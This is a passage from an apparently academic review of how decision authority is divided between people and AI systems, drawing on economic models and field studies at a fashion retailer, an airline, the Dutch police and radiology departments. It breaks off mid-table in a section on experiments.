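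Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, objected that designers automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary set of tasks. In the process plants and aircraft she had in mind, people were left to watch for faults and take over when one occurred.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails.

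Taking over from automation is also difficult, because skills fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring has to act without that preparation, usually when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, and that their successors would never learn the same skills.

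Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person who monitors a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot redo the work at the computer's speed, so they can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to approve a decision if it was not good enough to make it.

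The half-hour limit probably does not apply to a loan officer, who handles one file after another rather than watching a steady dial. Rare errors are still a problem. If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong and the officer sees 20 a day, she meets an error about once a week and has little reason to expect one in any given file. The "impossible task" is less of a problem when she has information that the system lacks, such as the effect of the roadworks. The objection is strongest where the reviewer has only the data that the system has already used.

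As remedies, Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could make systems fail obviously, and could have the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even when that is less efficient. A bank could apply the first remedy by having officers decide some applications without a score. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

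### Divisions of labour and of learning

Levels of automation form a single scale for deciding how much control should pass from the human to the machine. The organisation scholar Phanish Puranam instead treats a human and an algorithm as a small organisation, which a designer can arrange in more than one way.

The obvious arrangement is specialisation, in which the human and the AI each do the part they are better at. Puranam points out that with decisions, unlike most physical products, both can also do the same task, and the organisation can combine their answers so that some of the errors cancel out. Suppose the officer expects the bakery to take €180,000 next year, the system predicts €220,000, and the true figure turns out to be €205,000. The average of the two estimates is €5,000 out, while the officer was €25,000 out and the system €15,000. Averaging helps here because one estimate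 was too low and the other too high. If both had been too low, the average would have been worse than the better estimate.

Puranam's typology of divisions of labour combines this choice with the order of work.

| | Different tasks | The same task |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | The system estimates the risk, then the officer decides whether the loan suits the baker | The system judges the whole application, then the officer judges it again |
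| In parallel | The system estimates the risk, the officer rates the business plan, and a formula combines them | Both judge the application separately and the bank averages their answers |

In Puranam's scheme, a decision right amounts to acting last, since whoever acts last can accept or reject what came before. In the parallel arrangements nobody acts last, so much of the authority lies with whoever wrote the formula that combines the answers. If the bank gives the officer's answer a weight of 10%, she rarely changes the outcome, although she takes part in every decision.

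A second typology classifies human-algorithm pairs by how they learn. Its two dimensions are whether the human and the algorithm receive feedback separately or only on their joint result, and whether they can learn from each other's data, reasoning and outcomes. If feedback is only joint, either may draw the wrong lesson. For example, the bank makes a bad loan because the officer misread the baker's plan, and the analysts then adjust a risk model that was correct. Communication between the human and the algorithm reduces this danger, but it can be difficult when the algorithm handles more material than a person can read.

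People and algorithms that work in sequence adjust to each other even without communicating. For example, an officer who sees only the applications that the system lets through will learn only about those. Puranam's account is therefore fairly close to the co-production model, in which use of a system gradually changes what both sides do, except that a designer still chooses the arrangement within which they adjust.

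### Authority as one dimension of eight

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes tasks that a person and a generative AI system carry out together. The "tensor" is a grid with eight dimensions, one of which is decision-making authority. Others include how well defined the task is, whether the AI replaces or complements human effort, and how closely someone needs to audit the process and the output.

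Doshi and Moore list 20 levels of decision authority, ten with a human decision-maker and ten with an AI decision-maker. In both sets, the party that does not decide may supply options, give approval, hold a veto, receive information or take no part. The list covers cases that the older scale leaves out, such as a loan that an officer has approved but a fraud-detection system can still block. It also includes decisions that people keep from the AI, which then cannot learn from them. The awkward applications that some German bank staff processed by hand may be an example.

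Doshi and Moore put "human in the loop", meaning human approval, on the side of their scale where the AI holds the decision rights and the human only contributes. A bank's written procedure, however, would normally name the approving officer as the decision-maker. Either label could be right, depending on whether the officer examines the file or just clicks to approve. A designer therefore has to work out who really decides, without help from the scale, before placing a task on it.

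The grid is more useful for comparing cases that share a name. Doshi and Moore contrast two studies of AI in call centres. In one, an AI voice agent phoned people to gauge their interest in a financial product, and staff took over the resulting leads without verifying them. In the other, the AI suggested replies and a human agent chose whether to use them. It would be unwise to generalise from one study to the other.

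Doshi and Moore say that their framework alone probably cannot determine the best allocation of tasks. To choose among the levels, a designer also needs to know how people will behave once the rule is in place, which economists have modelled.

### Why a superior may prefer to know less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth, and some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each can make an effort to find out. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

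Their interests overlap only in part. The superior gains B from her own favourite project but only αB from the subordinate's favourite, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Likewise, the subordinate gains b from his favourite and βb from hers. If the superior has formal authority, her expected gain, before the cost of her effort, is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and picks her favourite. The second covers the cases in which only the subordinate is informed. She then accepts his proposal because αB is better than nothing, so he has real authority.

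The agent's research benefits him only when the principal is not informed herself, so his gain from being informed is (1 − E)b. The more likely she is to be informed, the less reason he has to investigate. If she gives him formal authority, his gain rises to (1 − βE)b because she can no longer overrule him. But when both are informed, his preferred option is chosen and she loses (1 − α)B. Aghion and Tirole describe this as a trade-off between initiative and loss of control.

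So a superior with too many subordinates to supervise may get more initiative from each of them. Aghion and Tirole also predict that superiors will keep decisions they already know a lot about and delegate those that matter more to the subordinate than to them. In an intermediate arrangement, the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the project later at some cost, so she intervenes only when the expected loss is large. A bank that lets a system send refusals but reopens a case after a serious complaint works similarly.

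### What changes when an AI does the checking

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by giving the superior an AI that investigates on her behalf. The players are a firm and a human agent, such as a driver or a hiring manager. The AI has no interests of its own. With probability E, which both players know, it discovers the value of every project at no extra cost. If it succeeds, it recommends the project the firm prefers.

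The firm moves first and gives the decision right to the human or the AI. The human then chooses how much effort to make, at a personal cost g(e). Next, whichever of the two lacks the decision right reports what it has found, in a form that the other can verify. Finally, the one with the decision right chooses a project. The expected payoffs are:

| Who has authority | Firm | Human | Human's choice of effort |
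|---|---|---|---|
| Human | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) |
| AI | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) | (1 − E)b = g′(e) |

In the last column, g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, and the left-hand side is the human's gain from it. Because β is at most 1, that gain is at least as large when the human has authority. A human who knows that the AI will usually decide is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". Under either arrangement, effort falls as the AI improves.

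The firm therefore has to weigh the AI's better-aligned choices against the effort it loses. If E is at least as large as α, the AI should have authority, because even a fully informed human serves the firm no better than the AI does on average. If E is smaller than α, the AI should have authority only when

(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ effort under human authority / effort under AI authority

The right-hand side is at least 1. When the human's interests match the firm's exactly, α is 1 and the left-hand side is also 1, so giving the AI authority cannot make the firm better off. The case for giving the AI authority gets stronger as the human's interests move further from the firm's.

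More surprisingly, a firm can earn less with an AI than without one if the AI succeeds too rarely. Suppose the AI has authority, b is 1 and effort costs e²/2. The human then chooses effort of 1 − E. If α is 0.8, a firm with no AI earns 0.8B. With an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, it earns about 0.69B, and it gets back to 0.8B only when E reaches 0.75. In this special case, the firm does better with no AI whenever E is below 2 − 1/α. If the human has authority, the threshold is E = α.

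These thresholds look high partly because the special case assumes that, without an AI, the human makes the maximum effort and always finds the answer. Few real loan officers could do this. Athey and colleagues also show more generally that a better AI always helps the firm if the human's interests are far enough from the firm's, or if effort does not react too strongly to the AI's quality.

These results lead to four types of AI. When the AI has authority, a firm might want the best available system (replacement AI) or choose a less reliable one to keep people alert (unreliable AI). When the human has authority, the firm might again want the best system (augmentation AI) or one whose recommendations the human dislikes, so that the human works harder to avoid them (antagonistic AI).

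Athey illustrated the last type with hiring, in an interview with Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school. Managers who prefer applicants like themselves would be content with an AI trained on their past choices. An unbiased AI might provoke them into reading every application so that they could argue for their favourites, which would increase their effort without reducing the bias. If the firm instead let the AI overrule them, the managers would be unmotivated.

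### An illustration of effort and AI quality

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a better AI can leave a firm worse off. A human's choice is worth 100 to the firm if the human is informed and 30 if not. The AI's recommendation is always worth 60. The human makes the final decision, but can follow the AI's recommendation when uninformed.

| Arrangement | Chance that the human is informed | Calculation | Expected value |
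|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70% | 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 30 | 79 |
| Human with an AI worth 60 | 40% | 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 60 | 76 |
| Human with an AI worth 45 | 65% | 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 45 | 80.75 |

If the human still investigated as often as before, the AI worth 60 would raise the expected value from 79 to 88, because an uninformed choice would now be worth 60 instead of 30. But the share of cases in which the human becomes informed falls by 30 percentage points, and in each of those cases the firm gets 60 instead of 100. This lowers the expected value by 12, so the firm ends up 3 worse off. The AI worth 45 would add only 4.5 if the human's effort stayed the same, but the drop in effort takes away just 2.75, so the firm ends up 1.75 better off.

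The point at which the result reverses depends on how the human's effort changes as the AI improves beyond 60. If effort stays at 40%, the firm does better than with the human alone once the AI's choice is worth more than 65, and better than with the weaker AI once it is worth more than about 68. If the human stops investigating, the firm gets only what the AI's choice is worth, so that has to exceed 79 to beat the human alone and 80.75 to beat the weaker AI. Above 80.75, the firm does better with the better AI however little the human investigates.

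The firm does better with the stronger AI if it has another way to maintain effort. With the AI worth 60 and effort held at 70%, it would get 88, well above 80.75. A bank might require officers to write their own assessment before they see the recommendation, although an officer could write a careless one. Athey and colleagues set such incentives aside to isolate the effect of authority. A firm would also find it awkward to explain to a rejected customer why it had picked the less accurate system. Experiments are needed to establish whether people reduce their effort as much as in this illustration.

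### What the designer takes as given

All these schemes assume that some of the most disputed choices have already been made. In both economic models, the list of projects and the firm's goals are already settled. At the bank, however, managers who follow different logics disagree about what makes a good loan, so B has no agreed value. The smaller loan that might suit the baker best may also not be on the list.

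People can also change α, the degree of shared interest. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that recruitment, training and career paths could affect it, but they take it as given. Co-production researchers study how it comes about. They would also question the assumption that everyone knows how good the AI is, since officers in two branches may expect different things of the same software and so put in very different amounts of effort.

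Doshi and Moore also fix the roles in their model, which has one human and one AI and leaves out the vendor, the risk managers and the customer. They place decision authority in the last stage of a task, after the data and cut-off have been chosen, although they acknowledge that the stages overlap.

A modeller could reply that models are meant to simplify. Athey told Miller that theoretical models can help organisations "think through the interactions" among choices about job design, incentives and training data. A simple allocation also yields testable predictions. The bank could give officers the AI as a fallback in half its branches, chosen at random, and count how often officers phone applicants to ask about their accounts. If the calls did not become less frequent, that would be evidence against the theory about effort, at least for that bank. The claim that authority is "negotiated"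 is much harder to test in this way.

The bank can also enforce a simple allocation, because its software can hold back a refusal until an officer approves it, and an auditor can check that the software did so. Nobody can enforce an informal understanding, such as the branch's band from 540 to 600, until someone writes it down.

This reply is more persuasive about formal authority than about real authority. The software can require the officer's click before a refusal takes effect, but it can't ensure that she reads the file. If she approves refusals without reading, she has formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense but little real authority. The co-production account would still be needed after the proposed experiment. If the calls fell in some branches but not in others, despite the same software and rules, the economic model could represent the difference only by giving the branches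 different parameter values. Somebody would have to watch the officers at work to find out why those values differed.

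## What fieldwork shows about authority when AI enters an organisation

Researchers have spent months or years in workplaces to find out why people defer to an AI system in one and ignore it in another. They interview staff, attend meetings and watch people use the system, which lets them compare what happens with the written procedure. They have studied a fashion company, an airline, a police force and several hospitals, among other organisations. In most of these, the division of authority shifted after the system arrived, often in ways nobody had planned.

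### A hiring system meant to do without experts

Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years at a large international organisation whose developers were building a machine-learning system to help choose job candidates. The developers wanted to get the human resources experts "out the loop". They expected an algorithm to learn from data what makes a good candidate, and to do so better than the experts could.

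The plan proved difficult because the system had to be independent of the experts for them to learn anything new from it, but it also had to fit their work to be useful. The developers therefore went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. Working closely with the technology made both groups think about how they reached their own conclusions, and they ended up with a hybrid practice that combined machine learning and expert judgment.

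The experts kept a say in a decision that the original plan would have taken from them, and gained some influence over the system's design. This fits the co-production model well, since the arrangement came from two years of work rather than a specification. It does not show that the organisation hired better people or that the arrangement will last. At JP Morgan Chase, similar joint work on hiring ended in automation.

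### Two projects at one fashion company

In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed a team of AI developers who needed to learn from experts but had no power to make the experts meet them. The team worked for a large New York fashion company that the researchers call Weave, and reported to its chief operating officer. Between October 2019 and December 2023, one of the researchers met the head of data science every month, joined the developers' weekly meetings, read their internal messages and went with them on store visits. The study compares two of the team's projects.

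The first project ran from May 2020 to May 2022 and concerned allocation. Each week Weave distributed about 5,000 products among some 180 stores, and ten employees called allocators decided how much of each product went where. They worked from a sales forecast but often departed from it, for instance when they knew that a product would sell slowly in a particular store. All ten reported to one manager, who emailed them and told them to offer the developers times for interviews. They did so, and also asked how the project was going and suggested what to build. Because the allocators all worked in much the same way, the developers could learn most of what they needed from a few of them.

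The allocators complained mainly that the forecasts were poor. The developers replaced the weighted moving average behind the forecasts with a neural network and left the allocators' screen as it was. Allocation decisions measurably improved in a trial with a small group in the summer of 2021, and all the allocators had the new forecasts by early 2022.

The second project, from July 2021 to December 2023, concerned staffing. Weave's executives wanted more sales for each dollar of store payroll, but three groups disagreed about what a good rota looked like. Finance managers wanted payroll to stay below a target share of sales. District managers wanted the number of staff to follow the number of customers. Store managers wanted to give their most senior full-time staff 40 hours every week, because they feared that cutting those hours would damage morale. The developers knew nobody who could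 tell the store managers to cooperate. The store managers answered to 36 district managers, and scheduling was a small part of their busy job. The developers chose nine store managers to interview and reached five.

Finance already had a spreadsheet that set each store's maximum working hours. One store manager explained that you could enter a random number and adjust it until the payroll target came out right. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the spreadsheet allowed 1,814. The developers eventually sided with finance, largely because its managers had been the most involved, and built a tool for adjusting each store's payroll target. In a 20-store trial, the tool had no effect on sales or costs compared with a control group. The store managers seemed mostly to ignore it, and Weave scrapped it in November 2023.

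The new tool refined the target that finance controlled, but this limit already had little effect on the store managers' decisions. The managers still controlled the rota, so they kept their real authority without having to argue for it.

The allocation project gave better information to the same decision-makers, as the AI-assistance model intends. But by the end of 2023 Weave employed only about half as many allocators. Narayanan and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and add that executives seemed to have decided that accurate forecasts left less for allocators to do. An allocator had more or less predicted it, telling the developers that with perfect forecasts "you wouldn't need us anymore". A company can leave a decision right unchanged and still cut half the people who hold it. The allocators helped the developers most, but they lost far more than the store managers, who had hardly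 found time for the developers.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude that developers can learn from experts more easily when one group clearly controls a task, when the task is central to that group's job, and when its members all do it in a similar way. This is plausible, but the two projects differed in all three respects, so we can't tell from comparing them which differences mattered. The technical problems also differed. Weave could check a forecast against later sales, but it couldn't use sales figures to decide whether loyal staff deserve 40 hours a week. The developers' inexperience is unlikely to explain the failure, since they had already completed one successful project.

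One of the study's recommendations is to give developers some formal authority, such as a deadline by which experts must answer a meeting request. This would have got the developers into more stores, but they still would not have known which of the three groups was right about the rota. That was a decision for Weave's executives, who in effect left it to a team with no authority over the people involved.

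### Three departments at an airline

The disagreement at Weave was partly about which goals were legitimate, and institutional logics are supposed to explain such disagreements. If logics affect who decides, people who hold different ones should give an AI system different amounts of control. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?* (2026) studies this question most directly. It examines three departments of a European airline, under the pseudonym BlueSky, using company reports and interviews with 21 people that averaged 46 minutes. One of the researchers also spent 48 hours at the airline's headquarters during a week-long visit, and one had previously worked for the company.

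The researchers describe two logics at BlueSky. Under the "instrumental-analytic" logic, which combines elements of the market and the corporation, people value efficiency, consistency and measurable performance. Under the "contextual-normative" logic, which draws on the profession and the community, they value judgment that suits the situation and a sense of ethical responsibility. The researchers also treat trust and distrust as separate attitudes that one person can hold at the same time. An analyst might trust a system to find the most profitable fare, but also distrust it because they are equally confident that it will sometimes do harm by charging that fare.

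Analysts in the customer relations department were preparing a telephone campaign for a credit card. In the past, the airline had called everyone who had taken more than 20 trips. The analysts, several of whom had PhDs, built a model to predict who would respond and sorted customers into groups. They kept the marketing department out of it because they thought its views would compromise the science.

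A statistical test indicated 11 customer groups. The marketing staff could not make sense of them, and one analyst admitted having no idea what some of them represented. The analysts then reversed the order of work and started by asking marketing how many groups it could use. They dropped customers who were implausible targets, such as someone living in Canada with no link to the bank, and worked out what the members of each group had in common. Marketing had always run the campaigns, but this was the first time it had a say in how the model divided the customers.

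The revenue management department, which sets airline ticket prices, bought a pricing system from an outside supplier and at first used it only for recommendations and alerts. On one route, analysts had always kept fares close to those of a low-cost rival. The system kept recommending higher fares. The analysts accepted these despite some misgivings, and the planes still filled up. After similar results on similar routes, the department let the system set fares on those routes automatically. The department's head wanted "as little intervention in the system as possible".

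Then a train accident left people in one region with no way to travel except flying. Demand rose and the system raised fares, as it was designed to do. The analysts stopped the system and revised its rules. They thought it irresponsible to profit from the accident and worried about the airline's reputation.

The airline's data science lab built a tool to forecast how much cargo space each flight would have. Cargo officers had relied on experience to accept or refuse bookings, and in busy periods they sometimes sent more to the airport than a plane could carry. The cargo manager told colleagues that the tool could bring in almost a million in extra revenue. But on one flight the forecast was 450 kilograms, the manager cautiously sent only 350, and even that could not be loaded.

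Some of the causes lay outside the lab's data. The load control office, which manages the distribution of weight, sometimes approved a cargo on one flight and refused the same cargo on an identical flight, and the data scientists could not see why. Some loaders were also much better than others at packing a hold. The lab responded by building safety margins into the forecasts, regularly comparing the forecasts with what was loaded, and collecting feedback from ground staff. Load control and the loaders had probably always had a good deal of authority over what flew, but the lab had designed its tool as if the booking alone determined it.

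| Department | First arrangement | Attitudes at that point | What disturbed it | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer relations | The model groups customers without input from marketing | Strong trust, little distrust | Marketing could not use the groups | The model finds groups, and analysts and marketers shape and interpret them |
| Revenue management | The system recommends fares, then sets them automatically on some routes | Guarded trust that became strong, little distrust | Fares rose after the train accident | The system sets routine fares, and analysts step in when a fare could seem unfair |
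| Cargo | The tool forecasts space to standardise booking decisions | Strong trust, little distrust | Freight that fitted the forecast did not fit the plane | The tool handles stable patterns, and people handle exceptions |

In the researchers' account, strong trust with little distrust leads to automation. Strong trust with strong distrust leads to augmentation, because people want both the system's abilities and protection from its mistakes. All three departments moved from the first pattern to the second, and each ended up with a mixture in which the system still did the routine work. Revenue management also went through an earlier, cautious trial, when trust was guarded and distrust was low, but the researchers leave this pattern out of their main theory because it occurred only once.

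Two practices helped the departments work with both logics. The first, "mindful evaluation", means treating an output as a proposal and checking it for fairness and practical fit as well as accuracy. A team leader in revenue management told junior analysts to challenge the system's output rather than simply click "approve". The second, "proactive safeguarding", means using routines to limit where and how the system acts. The same department ran regular contests between people and the machine. Analysts were not supposed to intervene under conditions where the machine did better. If people did better, the analysts tried to train the machine to match them.

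### Do logics explain what the airline did?

The airline study shows how institutional logics could shape authority, but it provides weaker evidence that they do. The researchers acknowledge that they first grouped what people told them into themes and only later interpreted those themes as institutional logics. They therefore did not measure anyone's beliefs beforehand and then predict which department would automate.

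A simpler explanation, that the departments were learning from mistakes, also fits most of the evidence. Each department gave the system more to do while it seemed to work, and brought people back when something went wrong. In the cargo case, for example, a forecast that puts too much freight at the airport is a failure under either logic.

The train accident is harder to explain in this way because the pricing system had not malfunctioned. It had detected a surge in demand and raised fares to match, so analysts who cared only about measured performance would have had little reason to intervene. But one analyst argued that angry passengers would cost the airline time and money to win back, which is a good market argument for stopping the system. The researchers say that the analysts had no clear evidence of long-term financial harm and acted on the airline's social commitments. That may well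 be right, but the interviews took place in a company that is proud of its awards for treating customers well, and its employees might naturally describe their motives in those terms.

A stronger test would compare airlines that use the same pricing system but differ in their commitment to the public. If only those with a strong commitment held fares down after an accident, differences in software could not explain the result.

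The case also gives some support to the human-in-the-loop model, since people used their power to stop an automated process. But there was no checkpoint where every fare waited for approval. They stopped the system because somebody noticed what it was doing and thought it was wrong. One team leader acknowledged that if the analyst is not alert, the system cannot understand such situations by itself.

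### Police officers who replaced the predictions

At BlueSky, both the people who overruled the system and their managers knew it was happening. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes a case in which the managers did not know. Waardenburg studied the Dutch police for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, and spent 565 hours observing a department of about 15 intelligence officers in one city. The data also include 33 interviews and observations of 47 management meetings. During the most intensive period, Waardenburg was there about three days a week and did some of the work.

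The police had developed a system to predict where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely. It divided the country into small squares and coloured the riskier ones on a map. Managers were supposed to use the predictions when deciding where to send officers. Because they hardly looked at the map, the job of explaining it fell to the intelligence officers, who had previously done low-status work such as searching databases for colleagues. An official evaluation recommended that the intelligence officers update the predictions with local knowledge, add information and explain why a crime was likely.

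At first the officers just passed the predictions on. To compile a weekly list, they had to choose a time slot from a menu 168 times. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

The officers then tried to find out what the predictions were based on. One explained that it made sense to send a patrol if a square was red because of past burglaries, but if it was red because the residents were wealthy, it made more sense to warn them to improve their locks. The data scientists gave the officers a list of the variables in the model but did not tell them which ones had produced a particular prediction. When an officer pointed out that the system was predicting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that it really was a parking area.

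The officers had more success in learning what the managers wanted, which was short, concrete advice. They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two. They left out predictions that made no sense to them, and added details such as poor locks or the names of possible suspects. The managers were pleased, and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. In the same period the station won a national award because burglaries had fallen by 47% in a year. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although Waardenburg notes that burglars may have moved to other kinds of crime.

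Eventually the officers stopped relying on the system. They asked their local IT desk for an Excel-based tool that summarised past crimes and made no predictions. They formed their own view of the problem, and sometimes checked afterwards whether the official predictions matched it. At management meetings they showed a single slide of advice that cited no source. The head of the intelligence department had told them not to bother the managers with which tools they had used. The managers usually followed the advice, and never noticed that it no longer came from the prediction system.

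This is close to Aghion and Tirole's case of the better-informed subordinate. The managers kept the formal right to decide where to send police, but real authority passed to the intelligence officers. The data scientists lost influence without realising it, because they still believed the intelligence officers were explaining the data scientists' predictions. If a citizen had asked why police were patrolling a certain street, a manager might have sincerely given the wrong answer. An auditor who read only the official procedure would have made the same mistake.

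Waardenburg argues that the officers could not get past the opacity of machine learning. This seems too strong for the system in question, which used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. Such a model gives each variable a weight and adds up the results:

log-odds of a crime = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here each x is one of the 47 predictive variables, such as the time since the last burglary, and each b is its weight. For any red square, the data scientists could in principle have listed the terms that raised the total most. That would not have explained why burglars liked the area, and individual weights can be misleading when variables are related. But one officer said even the top three variables would be better than nothing. The obstacle was probably as much organisational as mathematical. The data scientists worked in another building, seldom met the officers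 and did not think officers needed to understand the model.

Waardenburg also attended regional and national gatherings of intelligence officers, and by the end of the fieldwork, officers from different stations agreed on the need to replace the predictions. The division of authority seems to have been fairly similar across stations, which is not what one would expect from the co-production model. The stations shared the same hierarchy and the same distant data scientists, which may explain the similarity. However, Waardenburg observed only one station closely, so the others may have differed more than their officers' comments suggest.

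### Radiologists, radiographers and a second opinion from software

Radiologists look at the same image as the software, so they often have to compare its result with their own judgment, which the police managers never did. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgment and came without an explanation, which left the radiologist less certain than before.

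Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently took the tool's results into account in their final judgments. They put effort into questioning the tool and worked out how its results related to what they could see. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the results did not enter into their final decisions. The tool had almost no real authority there, although it was meant to augment the doctors' judgment in all three departments.

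In *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, Galsgaard and Buch describe hospitals where the procedure gave the software a more definite role. They studied two Danish radiology departments over 12 months in 2022 and 2023, with 14 staff, 24 interviews and 20 shadowing sessions of two to three hours each. They chose these departments because only two AI tools were in full use in Danish diagnostic radiology at the time.

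At the first hospital, the software graded knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. Radiographers, whose job is to produce good images and not to make diagnoses, sent each image to the system and received a written interpretation within 25 seconds. They then told the patient the result. If the system found no osteoarthritis, the patient could have an MRI scan within two hours instead of after a long wait.

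On the first day, an experienced radiographer supervising a colleague disagreed with the system's diagnosis. A senior radiologist looked at the images and agreed with the radiographer, who broke the protocol and sent the patient for an MRI scan. The project team then discussed having someone check every reading, but realised this would cancel out the saving in staff time. It decided to keep the procedure, say little about the error and have radiologists review the images within two to three weeks. The radiographer later regretted intervening and thought it would have been better to wait and see how the system did next time.

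The supervised radiographer drew a different lesson from the incident and began checking the X-rays before accepting the system's reading. When the radiographer strongly disagreed with the system, they consulted a senior colleague. This was not part of the job, and it made each examination take longer. According to the supervisor, radiographers decided what to do but did not make the "assessment" of the image. This division is odd because someone who must act on an assessment they suspect is wrong has to either assess the image again or do something they believe is a mistake.

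At the second hospital, radiologists screened women aged 50 to 69 for breast cancer. Normally two of them read each set of images, each without knowing the other's conclusion. The department let the software replace the first reader in low-risk cases, but a human second reader still examined every image. If the two disagreed, another radiologist looked at the case.

This small change affected the second reader more than anyone had intended, although the reader's formal task stayed the same. The screen showed who had read the images first, so the radiologist knew that the case was supposed to be low-risk if it was the software and higher-risk if it was a colleague. One radiologist admitted to zooming in on the software's markings to look for errors instead of examining the whole image objectively. The same radiologist had become more likely to call a woman back for further tests when the risk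 score was in the middle range, even without seeing anything suspicious in the images. A low score had less influence, and the radiologist found it easy to overrule.

The software was sometimes right when radiologists were wrong. In one case, two radiologists missed a cancer in an area the software had marked as suspicious. They called the woman back only because of something else in the same breast, and a third radiologist found the tumour at that examination. This radiologist now rechecks the software's marks and spends much longer on each image. The score's influence can therefore be useful as well as harmful. Whether it improves decisions overall depends on how often it draws attention to a real cancer and how often to nothing, which 20 shadowing sessions can't establish.

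The head of department said that responsibility was "always the doctor's and the doctor's alone". The radiologists were less sure what would happen if they and the software made the same mistake. One feared becoming a machinist who served the software and took the blame for it. The head also found that junior radiologists were losing the practice they needed because the software handled so many cases, an unintended effect of the kind Bainbridge described. The department limited the software to low-risk cases so that trainees could work on the more complex ones.

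Galsgaard and Buch conclude that AI does not simply dilute professional expertise, because staff develop a new kind of expertise in knowing when to trust, question or override the system. This fits the breast radiologists, who had the training and the right to disagree. It fits less well in the knee clinic, where a radiographer was checking diagnoses without the training, the time or a clear mandate.

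A different case study suggests that training matters in this way. Pieper and Gleasure (2025), in *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, studied an image-diagnosis system in the radiology branch of a medical care centre and found that specialists and non-specialists worked with it very differently. In their account, this difference drove cycles of learning that improved the algorithms, people's understanding and their working routines. They also point out that, in any such arrangement, it is difficult that people unavoidably learn from using the AI system the organisation expects them to correct. The radiologist who looked for errors only where the software had left a mark was already partly in that position.

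### What fieldwork can and cannot show

Much of what these researchers saw would not appear in any policy or usage log. The payroll spreadsheet at Weave would have shown that a store manager had filled it in, but not that the figure was made up. The Dutch police had an official process for interpreting predictions, and the officers who had abandoned the predictions still looked at them occasionally. At the knee clinic, a radiographer took the extra look at the X-ray quietly, outside the protocol. In each case, an observer had to be there or know people well enough for them to mention it.

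This closeness also has drawbacks. Researchers need an organisation's permission to study it, and at Weave the head of data science sponsored the research. Organisations that agree may be unusually proud of their AI or reflective about it. Researchers can also affect what they study. Waardenburg helped new intelligence officers settle in by showing them how to use the prediction system, which might have kept it in use a little longer.

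Most of these studies also leave it unclear whether decisions got better. Weave's two trials are the clearest evidence, because the company compared results with and without the new tool. The airline's evidence was full planes and a manager's revenue estimate, and the police's was a fall in burglaries with several possible causes. The fieldwork shows that the intelligence officers took over, but not whether this made policing better or worse, because nobody compared their advice with the predictions it replaced. Measuring the effect of AI advice on accuracy usually takes an experiment.

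The length of a study can change its conclusion. If the researchers had left Weave in early 2022, when all the allocators had their new forecasts, they would have described a successful case of augmentation. Because they stayed until the end of 2023, they also saw the loss of about half the allocators' jobs. The airline researchers, who spent a week on site, acknowledge that they observed the systems at only one point in time. The mixture of automation and human judgment they found may have been transitional.

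All of the systems were also weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. They forecast sales or cargo space, scored images, grouped customers or set prices, and none of them wrote an analysis or planned a long series of actions. Some of the findings may soon be out of date. An agent that could read the news might have noticed the train accident and asked the analysts whether to freeze fares. The police officers could have asked a current language model to explain a prediction, though its explanation could have been fluent but wrong.

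Other findings depend less on what the software can do. A more capable system would not have settled whether finance or the store managers should prevail at Weave, because they disagreed about what the rota was for. It also would not have given the radiographers permission to question a diagnosis. Better systems could even make cases like the police one more common, because managers who already accept a one-slide recommendation without asking where it came from have less reason to ask when the slide is more convincing.

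## What experiments show about deciding with AI

Experimenters, unlike most field researchers, can give the same cases to people with and without AI and count the mistakes. There are two standards for judging the result.

### Two yardsticks

Suppose a loan officer working alone correctly predicts 70% of the time whether a borrower will repay. The AI alone is right 80% of the time, and the officer with the AI's advice is right 76% of the time. The officer does better with the AI than alone, which researchers call "human augmentation". The pair does not achieve "human-AI synergy", which requires beating both the human alone and the AI alone.

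The shortfall comes from how the officer handles disagreements. If she and the AI make unrelated errors, 100 cases divide up like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 56 | 14 |
| Officer wrong | 24 | 6 |

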